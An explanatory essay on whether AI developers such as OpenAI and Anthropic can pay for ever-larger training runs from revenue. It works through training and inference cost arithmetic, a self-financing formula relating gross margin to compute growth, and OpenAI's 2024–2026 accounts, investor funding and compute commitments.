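# The feedback loop between AI revenue, investment and larger training runs

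## How revenue can pay for a larger training run

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop large AI models and sell access to them through monthly subscriptions and fees based on the amount of text processed. Much of the income goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. More compute allows a larger training run, the process that produces a model by using data to adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output). Larger runs tend to produce better models, which attract more customers. If those customers pay enough, their money covers an even larger run. Otherwise, the company has to get the difference from investors, lenders or suppliers, or slow down.

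Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, presents this loop as the business model of OpenAI, where she is chief financial officer. As evidence, she cites OpenAI's compute and revenue, which both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Compute, measured by the power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts to about 1.9, while run-rate revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year) grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. This growth fits the loop, but it also fits a simpler explanation in which investors pay for hardware that lets the company serve more customers, with no help from better models. Distinguishing between the two requires examining each link in the loop separately.

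### The links and where they break

Customers will pay a premium for a model as long as it can do something its rivals cannot. Many investors doubt that such an advantage lasts long, and Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) lists their reasons: competing models are converging in ability, the price of any fixed level of ability has collapsed since 2023, and customers on third-party platforms can switch models with almost no effort. The essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* puts the lead over open-source competitors at 6 to 12 months, which leaves little time to earn back the cost of a model. Morningstar's own analysts still expect the leading developers to keep some pricing power, because they can learn from heavy use how to improve their products and their size lowers their costs. A lead of a few months is worth a great deal to buyers who need the best model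 available, but almost nothing to those for whom last year's model is good enough.

Customers' payments must also exceed the cost of answering their requests. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after that cost. Flat monthly fees can reduce it, because heavy users pay the same as light users but cost more to serve. Goedecke, in *AI inference is obviously profitable*, estimates that using Anthropic's coding tool at metered prices would cost ten times as much as using it on a subscription. Price cuts can also reduce the margin. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent, which preserves the margin only if the cost of serving the model has fallen by the same proportion. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that recent software work lowered serving costs by 20 per cent, much less than the price cut.

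Having more customers than a company planned for can do the same damage. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, after demand exceeded its plans and it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. Anthropic had the same problem a year later, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

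Turning a surplus into hardware takes time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so a company orders compute before it has earned the revenue to pay for it. Spending may also grow faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's total. They therefore have some room to increase their compute faster than chip production grows by outbidding other buyers, but that room shrinks as their share rises.

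More hardware doesn't automatically produce a better model either. Customers and researchers compete for the same chips, and researchers may have better uses for their share than one very large training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for the earlier GPT-4.5. Returns also diminish. Amodei describes them as logarithmic, which means that each further step of improvement requires multiplying compute by a constant factor. The feedback loop is therefore worth little unless spending keeps growing. A company that spends the same amount every year can still improve its models through better methods and cheaper chips, but it gains nothing more from scale.

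### What it costs to train a model and to run it

Training is a fixed cost. The company pays it once per model, before the model has earned anything, and it is the same whether ten people use the model or a billion. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, costs money each time.

Language models process text as tokens, pieces of about a word or less. For every token, each of a model's *N* parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so inference, which runs forward through the model once per token, takes about 2*N* operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6*N* operations per token, or 6*ND* for *D* tokens of training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) sets out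 this count, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses 6*ND* as the common approximation.

The rules leave out the computation that grows with the length of the text a model processes at once. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes this term and shows that it becomes negligible for very large models or short texts, but it may still matter when a customer puts a whole library of code into one request. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case *N* counts only the active ones.

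A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations to train. Each token it later processes takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so it must process 30 trillion tokens before inference has used as many operations as training did. By these rules of six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each inference token, that point always comes at three times the number of training tokens, whatever the model's size.

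Spending on inference overtakes spending on training sooner when measured in dollars than in operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars by dividing by the number a chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. They assume a rent of $1.50 to $3 for a chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the main phase of training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that peak. At $2 and 25 per cent, the hypothetical model costs about $13.5 million to train. Inference uses the chips less efficiently. If it achieves 10 per cent of the peak, a million tokens cost about $1.10, and the serving bill overtakes the training bill after some 12 trillion tokens. Goedecke reaches a similar figure, about one dollar per million tokens for a model of 70 billion parameters, from the purchase price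 of older chips, a five-year life and the electricity bill. He compares this with the $4.50 that OpenAI charges for one of its small models and concludes that margins of 70 or 80 per cent are plausible. Such margins are plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for them because nobody outside OpenAI knows how large that model is.

A company's compute bill covers much more than the final training run and serving paying customers. Before the final run, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for about a tenth to a quarter of spending on research and development (R&D) compute at the three companies they could examine. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all R&D compute in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on inference.

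ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying subscribers, according to Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. Free users may later subscribe or see advertisements, but until then serving them costs money and brings in no revenue. Companies have some freedom in where they record that cost. Anthropic's accounts separate it from the cost of serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), while Obsolete interprets OpenAI's serving costs as including free users. A company that moved the cost of free use out of its serving costs would report a higher gross margin without spending any less. Such choices may partly explain why OpenAI's accounts give a gross margin of 43 per cent for 2025, while the adjusted figure in The Decoder's report is 33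 per cent.

### The self-financing condition

These quantities are enough to work out how fast a company can grow on its own revenue. Call its total compute spending in a year *S*. A share *s* of this goes on serving paying customers, and the rest on research, training and free users. Let *R* be revenue and *m* the gross margin, and assume for the moment that compute is the only cost of serving. By definition

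*m* = (*R* − *sS*) / *R*

and solving for revenue gives

*R* = *sS* / (1 − *m*).

Now let the company put every dollar of revenue into next year's compute. Next year's spending can then be at most *R*, so the largest possible growth factor is

*R* / *S* = *s* / (1 − *m*).

The left-hand side is revenue per compute dollar. An outsider can calculate it from two lines of a company's accounts without knowing *s* or *m*.

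Suppose a company spends $10 billion on compute, uses half of it to serve customers and earns a gross margin of 50 per cent. The $5 billion of serving compute brings in $10 billion of revenue, enough to pay for the same amount of compute next year, including the half used for research. If the company wants to triple its compute, it needs $30 billion. To earn that at the same margin, it would have to spend $15 billion on serving, one and a half times its entire compute budget. Even if it stopped all research and used all its compute to serve customers, it would earn $20 billion, only enough to double its compute. OpenAI is attempting an increase of this size. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

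The table gives the share of compute that must serve paying customers for revenue to cover next year's bill.

| Gross margin | Compute stays level | Compute doubles | Compute triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 150% |
| 67% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 85% | 15% | 30% | 45% |

Below a margin of two-thirds, no division of the chips allows a tripling. A company that wants to triple while keeping half its compute for research needs a margin of about 83 per cent. The margin has such a large effect because the permitted growth is inversely proportional to 1 − *m*, the cost of earning a dollar. Raising the margin from 50 to 75 per cent halves that cost and doubles the permitted growth.

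Amodei's own illustration of the industry falls in the middle of this range. He imagines a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, uses half of it to serve customers, and takes in $150 billion in revenue, for a profit of $50 billion. The implied margin is two-thirds and the growth factor is 1.5. The company is very profitable, but its revenue covers only half the cost of a tripling. Amodei meant the example to describe an industry whose growth has levelled off, and it works well for that purpose.

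A company cannot freely choose its values of *m* and *s* from the table. Competition limits *m*. Amodei expects margins to survive because only three or four companies will be able to afford the business and their models differ, but that is a forecast about how rivals will behave. The company chooses how much compute to buy, but demand largely determines *s*, the share of it that earns money. If demand is strong enough, management could raise *s* by moving compute from research to paying customers. Revenue per compute dollar would rise for a while, but then the company's models would fall behind and its margin would shrink.

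### What the formula leaves out

Besides compute, companies pay for staff and advertising, and give up part of their revenue to the cloud platforms that resell their models. If these costs take a fraction *f* of revenue, the growth factor falls to (1 − *f*)*s* / (1 − *m*). With *f* at 20 per cent, the company that serves with half its compute at a 50 per cent margin can no longer maintain its fleet and can afford only four-fifths of it. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, but 66 cents after partner fees and marketing.

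Serving and research capacity also differ in price. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its most capable models on premium hardware and handles high-volume requests on cheaper machines. A given share of spending therefore does not correspond to the same share of chips. The formula also measures spending rather than computing operations. As chips improve, a company can run more operations on the same budget, so tripling the operations in a training run may require somewhat less than triple the spending.

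The timing of payments matters more than any of this. The formula assumes that a company pays for next year's compute out of this year's revenue. Under many contracts, however, a cloud company builds the data centre and bills the developer once the capacity is running. Next year's revenue can then pay next year's bill, so the developer can triple its compute as long as its revenue triples on the same schedule. It only needs to earn at least one dollar for each dollar it spends on compute that year.

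But somebody still had to pay for the building in advance, and the developer has promised to pay for capacity whether or not the customers arrive. Amodei gave a deliberately extreme example of the risk, in which a company whose revenue has been growing tenfold a year orders $1 trillion of compute a year on the assumption that the trend will hold. If revenue then came in at $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic's real contracts carry the same risk, because it has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of compute and needs annual revenue on that scale to recoup it.

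### Retained income and outside capital

A company can pay for a larger training run with retained income, which is money from customers that it keeps and reinvests, or with outside capital, which comes from selling shares, taking loans or getting credit from suppliers. Most companies do both. OpenAI says in its July 2026 statement that product revenue, private capital and commercial partnerships each help pay for its growth. Either source can buy the same chips, but the source affects how fast the company can expand and what would make it stop expanding.

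A company that relies on retained income can grow no faster than *s* / (1 − *m*). Outside capital lets it grow faster, and the formula shows how much it must raise to cover the gap between its revenue and its compute bill. The example company has $10 billion of compute, half of it serving customers at a 50 per cent margin. If it triples its compute every year, it first earns $10 billion and faces a bill of $30 billion, so it must raise $20 billion. A year later it earns $30 billion, faces a bill of $90 billion and must raise $60 billion. The next two gaps are $180 billion and $540 billion. Its margin and revenue per dollar of compute have not changed, but its need for outside money triples every year, and at some point investors will be unable or unwilling to provide it. *How the AI Labs Make Profit* guesses that OpenAI or Anthropic might still raise $250 billion to $500 billion, and considers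 $1 trillion very unlikely. A commenter on the essay replies that a stock market listing would give them access to more capital. Either way, the example company reaches the limit within about four years unless its margin rises or its growth slows.

Revenue also matters in this version of the loop, partly because current sales are the best evidence investors have of future profits. This is why, according to Amodei, no developer devotes all its compute to training. Without revenue, it could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. A loop that depends on outside capital can therefore stop while a company is still gaining customers, if investors lower their expectations. A company that funded its training from retained income would not be affected until it lost customers.

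### Reading an operating loss

OpenAI's operating loss grew from $8.78 billion in 2024 to $20.92 billion in 2025, according to the accounts that Obsolete reproduces. *How to think about AI company finances* (Lee, 2026) responds to the common argument that such losses show the whole arrangement is failing. It describes a chain of coffee shops whose losses grow as it expands, although every shop is on the same path to profit. Each shop pays $6,000 a month in rent and sells coffee for $4 a cup, which costs $2 to make. A new shop loses $5,500 in its first month and breaks even after about a year. The owner opens two more shops at the start of the second year and four at the start of the third, so the chain's total losses in those opening months rise from $5,500 to $10,500 to $14,500. The chain becomes profitable when the owner slows down the openings.

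Lee contrasts this with MoviePass, a company that sold cinema subscriptions. In the first half of 2018, it took in $121 million and spent $313 million on tickets, so growth could only increase its losses. Whether a company's gross margin is positive is therefore more informative than its operating loss, and OpenAI's gross margin is positive. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company was profitable on inference and would be very profitable if it did not pay for training (Willison, 2025).

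A coffee shop goes on earning for years after it opens, while a model may lead the field for only months. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei, objected that a developer which stopped training would enjoy its profits for about two months and then lose its margins along with its lead. On this view, part of the training budget is more like rent than spending on new shops, because the company must pay it just to keep its existing customers. Amodei's answer is that each model can make money while the company loses it, because the next model costs so much more than the last. Lee's coffee shop analogy holds to the extent that Amodei is right. A positive gross margin shows that growth helps, but it doesn't show that the surplus from a model arrives before the model is out of date.

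A company can have an operating loss without running out of cash. Anthropic recorded an operating loss for the first half of 2026, but its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion, a figure reported by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Amodei goes further and argues that profits and losses in this industry mostly reflect errors in forecasting demand. In his example, a company buys $100 billion of compute and earns three dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute it uses to serve customers. If customer demand uses only $30 billion of that compute, revenue is $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion, but its researchers have the remaining $70 billion of compute to work with. If demand uses $70 billion, revenue is $210 billion and the company makes a profit of $110 billion, but its researchers have only $30 billion of compute.

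## OpenAI: growth paid for by investors

OpenAI first tried the loop in June 2020, when it began selling access to its newest language model, GPT-3. Customers' software sent text to the model through an application programming interface (API) and received a continuation. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) said it was selling a product partly to help cover its costs. It gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model: sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work; most organisations could not afford to run so large a model themselves; and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the model.

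When OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September, it reported that developers had submitted tens of thousands of applications for its API (OpenAI, 2020). Applications did not guarantee revenue, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much of the next model's cost customers would cover.

### Forecasts from 2020 to 2022

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), published a month after the API was released, Andy Jones argued that large companies could already afford a far bigger model but hadn't noticed. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital expenditure, so they could afford $1 billion for a project a hundred times larger than GPT-3. Jones expected such projects within months and noted that several at once could use up Nvidia's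 supply of chips.

One objection Jones considered was commoditisation. If many companies trained similar models, competition would push the profit on each towards zero, and patents don't protect trained models as they do new drugs. Jones doubted that this would matter while the models still had so much human work to take over, though he thought it might in the longer term.

He was wrong about the timing. Nine months later, he wrote in the comments that reality had fallen well short of his fears and that persuading people with large budgets was harder than he had thought. His guess about the size of the budgets has proved more accurate. OpenAI's research and development costs reached $7.81 billion in 2024, about 500 times his estimate for GPT-3, although that sum covers all of the company's research rather than a single model.

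GPT-3 itself did become a commodity. By the summer of 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a free model of similar size and somewhat lower quality. Generating 150 million words with BLOOM cost about $240 in rented hardware, while OpenAI charged about $4,000 for the same amount of text. OpenAI escaped this price competition by selling a better product, but has since faced it again. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models in 2026 after business customers moved some of their work to cheaper Chinese ones.

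A more cautious forecast from 2020 treated AI as another cloud technology and expected its revenue to grow like that of Amazon's cloud business, which opened in 2006 and took about ten years to reach $10 billion a year. Willison's *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth* quotes a CNBC report that OpenAI reached $10 billion in annual recurring revenue less than three years after it launched ChatGPT. The forecast also included a warning that if models proved easy to copy, the first $100 million training run to lose money might be the last. OpenAI had an operating loss of $8.78 billion in 2024, and investors gave it more money.

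In 2022 a researcher studying the spread of GPT-3-like models described how a company could deploy a model at a small but profitable scale, use the revenue to deploy at a larger one, and repeat. The researcher expected the leading developers to stay ahead because they had started first, and estimated that even a very large deployment would cost about a fifth as much as developing the model. In early 2023 the researcher revised that estimate, concluding that the most successful models use much more compute in deployment than in development. OpenAI then lost its lead in quarterly revenue to Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. The researcher had also written in 2022 that growth could jump suddenly when a promising product attracts a large investment before it has earned much. OpenAI's growth has depended on such jumps.

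Some readers of Jones's essay had expected this in 2020. One commenter described OpenAI as a start-up without Google's money, betting that each larger model would be impressive enough to attract funding for the next. Another comment suggested that the API might be a way to show investors how OpenAI would eventually make money, which could bring in the $10 billion it needed to keep up with Google.

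### Compute and revenue from 2023 to 2025

By January 2026 OpenAI had three years of figures to support its account of the loop. The table compares Friar's series with two press reports from the time. The press figure for 2023 comes from *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*, by Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo, and the one for 2024 comes from the CNBC report.

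| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue, Friar | Annualised revenue, press | Friar's revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $5.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | – | over $10.5 billion |

Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and says OpenAI firmly believes more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. The ratio in the last column is very steady, partly because of rounding. With the press figures, revenue per gigawatt rises from $8 billion in 2023 to about $9 billion in 2024 and more than $10 billion in 2025. CNBC's figure leaves out licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-off deals, so part of the difference may come from how revenue is defined.

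Even a perfectly steady ratio would be little evidence of cause, because any two quantities that triple every year move together, and three pairs of numbers are too few to separate the possible reasons. The gigawatts also include capacity used for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent almost three times as much on R&D compute as on inference in 2024. If a chip shortage was limiting sales, OpenAI could have moved some chips from its researchers to its customers. It chose not to, presumably because it expected the research to be worth more later.

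There are at least three ways to explain the match. The simplest is that capacity limits sales, so each new data centre lets OpenAI serve more waiting customers. This was true for part of 2025, when demand exceeded the company's plans and it paid high prices for extra capacity, but it is a less convincing explanation for the whole period. Friar writes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage, and she made "practical adoption" the priority for 2026. In the same month, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026) reported her view that most organisations were barely using what the models could already do. A company with that problem needs customers to find more uses for its models, which more chips won't achieve.

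Another possibility is that a larger research budget produces better models, which then sell. The loop depends on this effect, which is slower because a company has to train a model before selling it. Sales in 2026 did respond to new models. OpenAI told investors that growth accelerated after it released the GPT-5.6 family in July, according to Gizmodo, and sales surged again when GPT-6 came out in September. However, OpenAI also cut prices in July. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* credits the recovery to the new models, the price cuts and a sharper focus on AI agents, and the revenue figures don't separate their effects.

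The causation may also run the other way, with OpenAI buying compute because it expects revenue. Its 2025 contracts fit this explanation well. Investor.bg's *Финансовите предизвикателства на OpenAI надвисват над сделките с Oracle и Broadcom*, a summary of a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, lists commitments of about $60 billion a year to the cloud company Oracle, $18 billion to a data-centre venture and $10 billion for custom chips. OpenAI's revenue for the year was on track to reach $13 billion, so contracts of this size depend on expected revenue rather than current sales. If a company orders compute to match its forecasts and the forecasts turn out to be right, compute and revenue will rise together even if the extra compute does not increase sales.

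Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages, "against real demand signals", which also describes demand leading to investment. All three explanations probably hold to some degree, but they imply different outcomes when a forecast is wrong. If compute alone drove sales, the new capacity would fill up anyway, but if purchases follow forecasts, the company has to pay for capacity it has too few customers to fill.

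By August 2026, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) was putting less weight on the number of gigawatts and more on how much useful work OpenAI gets from each unit of compute. She gives early results for Jalapeño, the company's first custom inference chip, and says that growth pays for further investment in research, infrastructure and safety. If such chips do make serving cheaper, revenue could grow faster than compute. That would be better for OpenAI than the steady ratio from January, because at a constant $10 billion per gigawatt the company has to buy three times the power to triple its sales.

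### Who paid for the growth

Business Chief's *Open AI CFO* quotes Friar as saying that OpenAI built its model so that "growth is earned, not subsidised". The company's accounts do not support this. The writer Ed Zitron published the main figures in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited documents that the Financial Times verified.

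| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by $5.57 billion. Sales and marketing cost slightly more than that, so the operating loss was larger than the entire research budget. In accounting terms, outside money had to cover all research spending and the rest of the loss.

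OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold and its total costs 2.7-fold, so its operating loss fell from $2.37 to $1.60 per dollar of revenue. The gross margin implied by the accounts rose from 28 to 43 per cent, but the adjusted margin fell over the same two years, so neither trend is a sound basis for an argument.

The "nearly 8X" in Zitron's headline refers to the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. Most of that increase did not involve cash. When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in 2025, it recorded a $41.55 billion loss because certain investors' rights had risen in value. That charge doesn't affect whether sales can pay for compute.

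The operating loss also overstates how much cash OpenAI used. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded an operating loss of $9.3 billion but spent only $3.7 billion more cash than it took in, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Paying staff in shares explains $2.3 billion of the difference. Existing shareholders bear that cost because their stakes shrink, but OpenAI doesn't have to raise new funding to cover it.

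OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, allow a rough test of the self-financing condition. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion booked as research and development and $6.05 billion booked as cost of revenue. If all of this was for compute, OpenAI earned about 79 cents of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. Microsoft also receives 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, and some of the $16.6 billion may be that share. Subtracting the full 20 per cent of revenue from the payments raises the figure to 93 cents, while counting payments to other suppliers would lower it. Because the figure is below a dollar, OpenAI could not have maintained its compute spending from revenue alone, even with no staff to pay. Its compute budget is nonetheless roughly tripling in 2026.

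Earlier documents suggest even higher serving costs. According to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, Zitron put OpenAI's inference costs at $3.77 billion for 2024 and $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025. He argued that these costs were using up all of the company's revenue, but he compared them with minimum revenue figures calculated from Microsoft's share. The audited accounts have since given higher figures. For 2024, the minimum was $2.47 billion and the audited figure is $3.7 billion.

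His inference figures are harder to dismiss. For both years they exceed the audited cost of revenue, which should include the cost of serving customers. If both sets of documents are accurate, OpenAI must record a good part of its inference costs under another heading, perhaps research. The 43 per cent gross margin would then exclude some of the cost of running the models.

### Revenue and losses in 2026

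OpenAI's adjusted results leave out large items such as staff shares, but they are the only series that covers all three quarters. The first quarter's figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*, and those for the other two come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The first quarter's loss in dollars is calculated from the margin.

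| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | about $7.0 billion | $1.22 |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.50 |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

Without the adjustments the losses are larger. SiliconANGLE gives $12.3 billion for the second quarter.

OpenAI's third quarter was clearly better than its second. Revenue grew by about half, or about $3.3 billion, while costs rose by about $4.1 billion. The company lost slightly more overall but less on each dollar of sales, much like Lee's coffee chain in the months when it opens new shops.

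Quarterly revenue measures past sales, so investors pay closer attention to the run rate. OpenAI calculates it by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. The run rate was about $20 billion at the start of 2026 and about $25 billion in April, when Semafor reported that this implied growth of only 19 per cent for the year. By mid-August it was about to pass $40 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026).

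Media reports in late September put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion, based on what the company had told investors. In October OpenAI told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) explains that the higher number came from an attempt to count revenue the way Anthropic does. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI normally doesn't count the full value of such sales. A month earlier, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) had described this difference as the main obstacle to comparing the two companies.

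Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the model's developer receives $20. The developer can report revenue of $20, or revenue of $100 and a cost of $80, but either way it has $20 to spend on compute. The extra $20 billion in OpenAI's run rate may therefore have been a fair measure of demand for its models, but it did not add $20 billion to what OpenAI could spend on training runs.

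OpenAI's run rate then stopped growing. It was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The outlook must have been a little over $60 billion, which would have been a third tripling in a row. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, the successor to the popular GPT-6. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected.

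This missed forecast helps distinguish between the three explanations. If a lack of capacity had been the problem, customers would have been queuing, but the people who spoke to the Journal described the opposite. The stall fits the view that sales depend on product quality, and it shows that people will not always pay more for a newer model. It also fits the view that OpenAI orders compute according to its forecasts, since its commitments did not shrink when sales fell short.

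Two months is a short time, though, and the slow spring of 2026 also looked like the end of rapid growth before the run rate doubled in the following six months. Even if the run rate stays at $50 billion, revenue in the fourth quarter will be about $12.5 billion, 25 per cent more than in the third. Advertising in ChatGPT, another source of growth, began in 2026 and has reached an annualised $3 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts paying ChatGPT customers at about 100 million, or 8.5 per cent of weekly users, up from 50 million in February.

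If OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue is $12.5 billion, its 2026 revenue would be about $35 billion. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute spending for the year at $50 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute would be about 70 cents, no better than in 2025. OpenAI's sales have grown very fast, but its spending has grown just as fast, so it is no closer to covering its compute spending from revenue.

### What investors supplied and what OpenAI promised them

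Investors have made up the difference, putting about $50 billion into OpenAI in the year to September 2025, according to Investor.bg. In March 2026 the company announced a $122 billion round that valued it at $852 billion. The Next Web calls it the largest private round in Silicon Valley's history. Some of OpenAI's investors are also suppliers, and some are customers. SoftBank and Microsoft paid OpenAI $1.17 billion in 2025, equal to about 9 per cent of its revenue.

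The money came in faster than OpenAI spent it. At the end of 2025 the company had just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash. By the end of September 2026 it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years at the third quarter's rate of loss.

Unlike lenders, shareholders cannot demand repayment. OpenAI offered them growth. In 2025 it forecast revenue of $100 billion by 2028 and $200 billion by 2030. By spring 2026 it had raised the 2030 target to $280 billion, and The Next Web reports that its $852 billion valuation depended on such growth. In early October OpenAI also told investors that it projected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026). Reaching that target required growth of 40 per cent in three months, but the run rate did not grow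 in the first two.

To reach its 2030 target, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue by about 68 per cent a year from $35 billion in 2026, which is slower than it has grown in any recent year. The difficulty is paying for compute, because the company has committed to buying around $750 billion of it by the end of the decade. With steady growth of 68 per cent, revenue would total about $600 billion from 2027 to 2030. Assuming for simplicity that all of the commitments fall due in those four years, OpenAI could sustain that growth, spend all its revenue on compute, and still be about $150 billion short. The money on its balance sheet would cover most of that gap, but not the cost of staff, marketing or any compute it has yet to order.

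If revenue instead stayed at $50 billion a year, four years of sales plus the present balance sheet would total $330 billion, less than half of the $750 billion in commitments. OpenAI would have to renegotiate its contracts or raise several hundred billion dollars from investors after its growth had stopped. Friar says OpenAI signs flexible contracts to guard against this, so the true obligation may be smaller.

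Investors have already become somewhat more careful. OpenAI sought in the autumn to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. The lower valuation is still almost 50% higher than in March, but annualised revenue has doubled since then, so the valuation has fallen from 34 times annualised revenue to 25 times. In June, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which would give it access to a larger pool of capital and which many expected in the autumn. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that the company has postponed the listing. OpenAI now aims to list in 2027.

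## GPT-5: whether one model earned back its cost

Each year, OpenAI earns revenue from one model while paying to develop a more expensive successor, so its annual losses don't show whether each model earns back its own cost. If Dario Amodei is right that each model earns more than it cost, the losses will end once models stop getting more expensive. Otherwise, investors are also covering a loss on each model, and slower growth in model costs alone won't end it.

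Sam Altman has claimed that OpenAI would be very profitable without the cost of training. This does not establish whether the surplus from serving customers is large enough to repay that cost. In December 2025 he added that OpenAI would become profitable much earlier if its training budget were not growing so aggressively, according to Search Engine Journal.

### Amodei's example

Amodei made his argument in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. In his example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and makes $200 million in revenue from it in 2024. Each later model costs ten times as much as the one before and brings in twice its cost a year later.

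| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year, although both of the models it has sold brought in twice what they cost to train. Amodei called the example cartoonish and assumed that each model would still be profitable after inference costs. With revenue at twice the training cost, that requires a gross margin above 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, the second model's $2 billion in revenue would leave $600 million after inference, $400 million less than the model cost to train.

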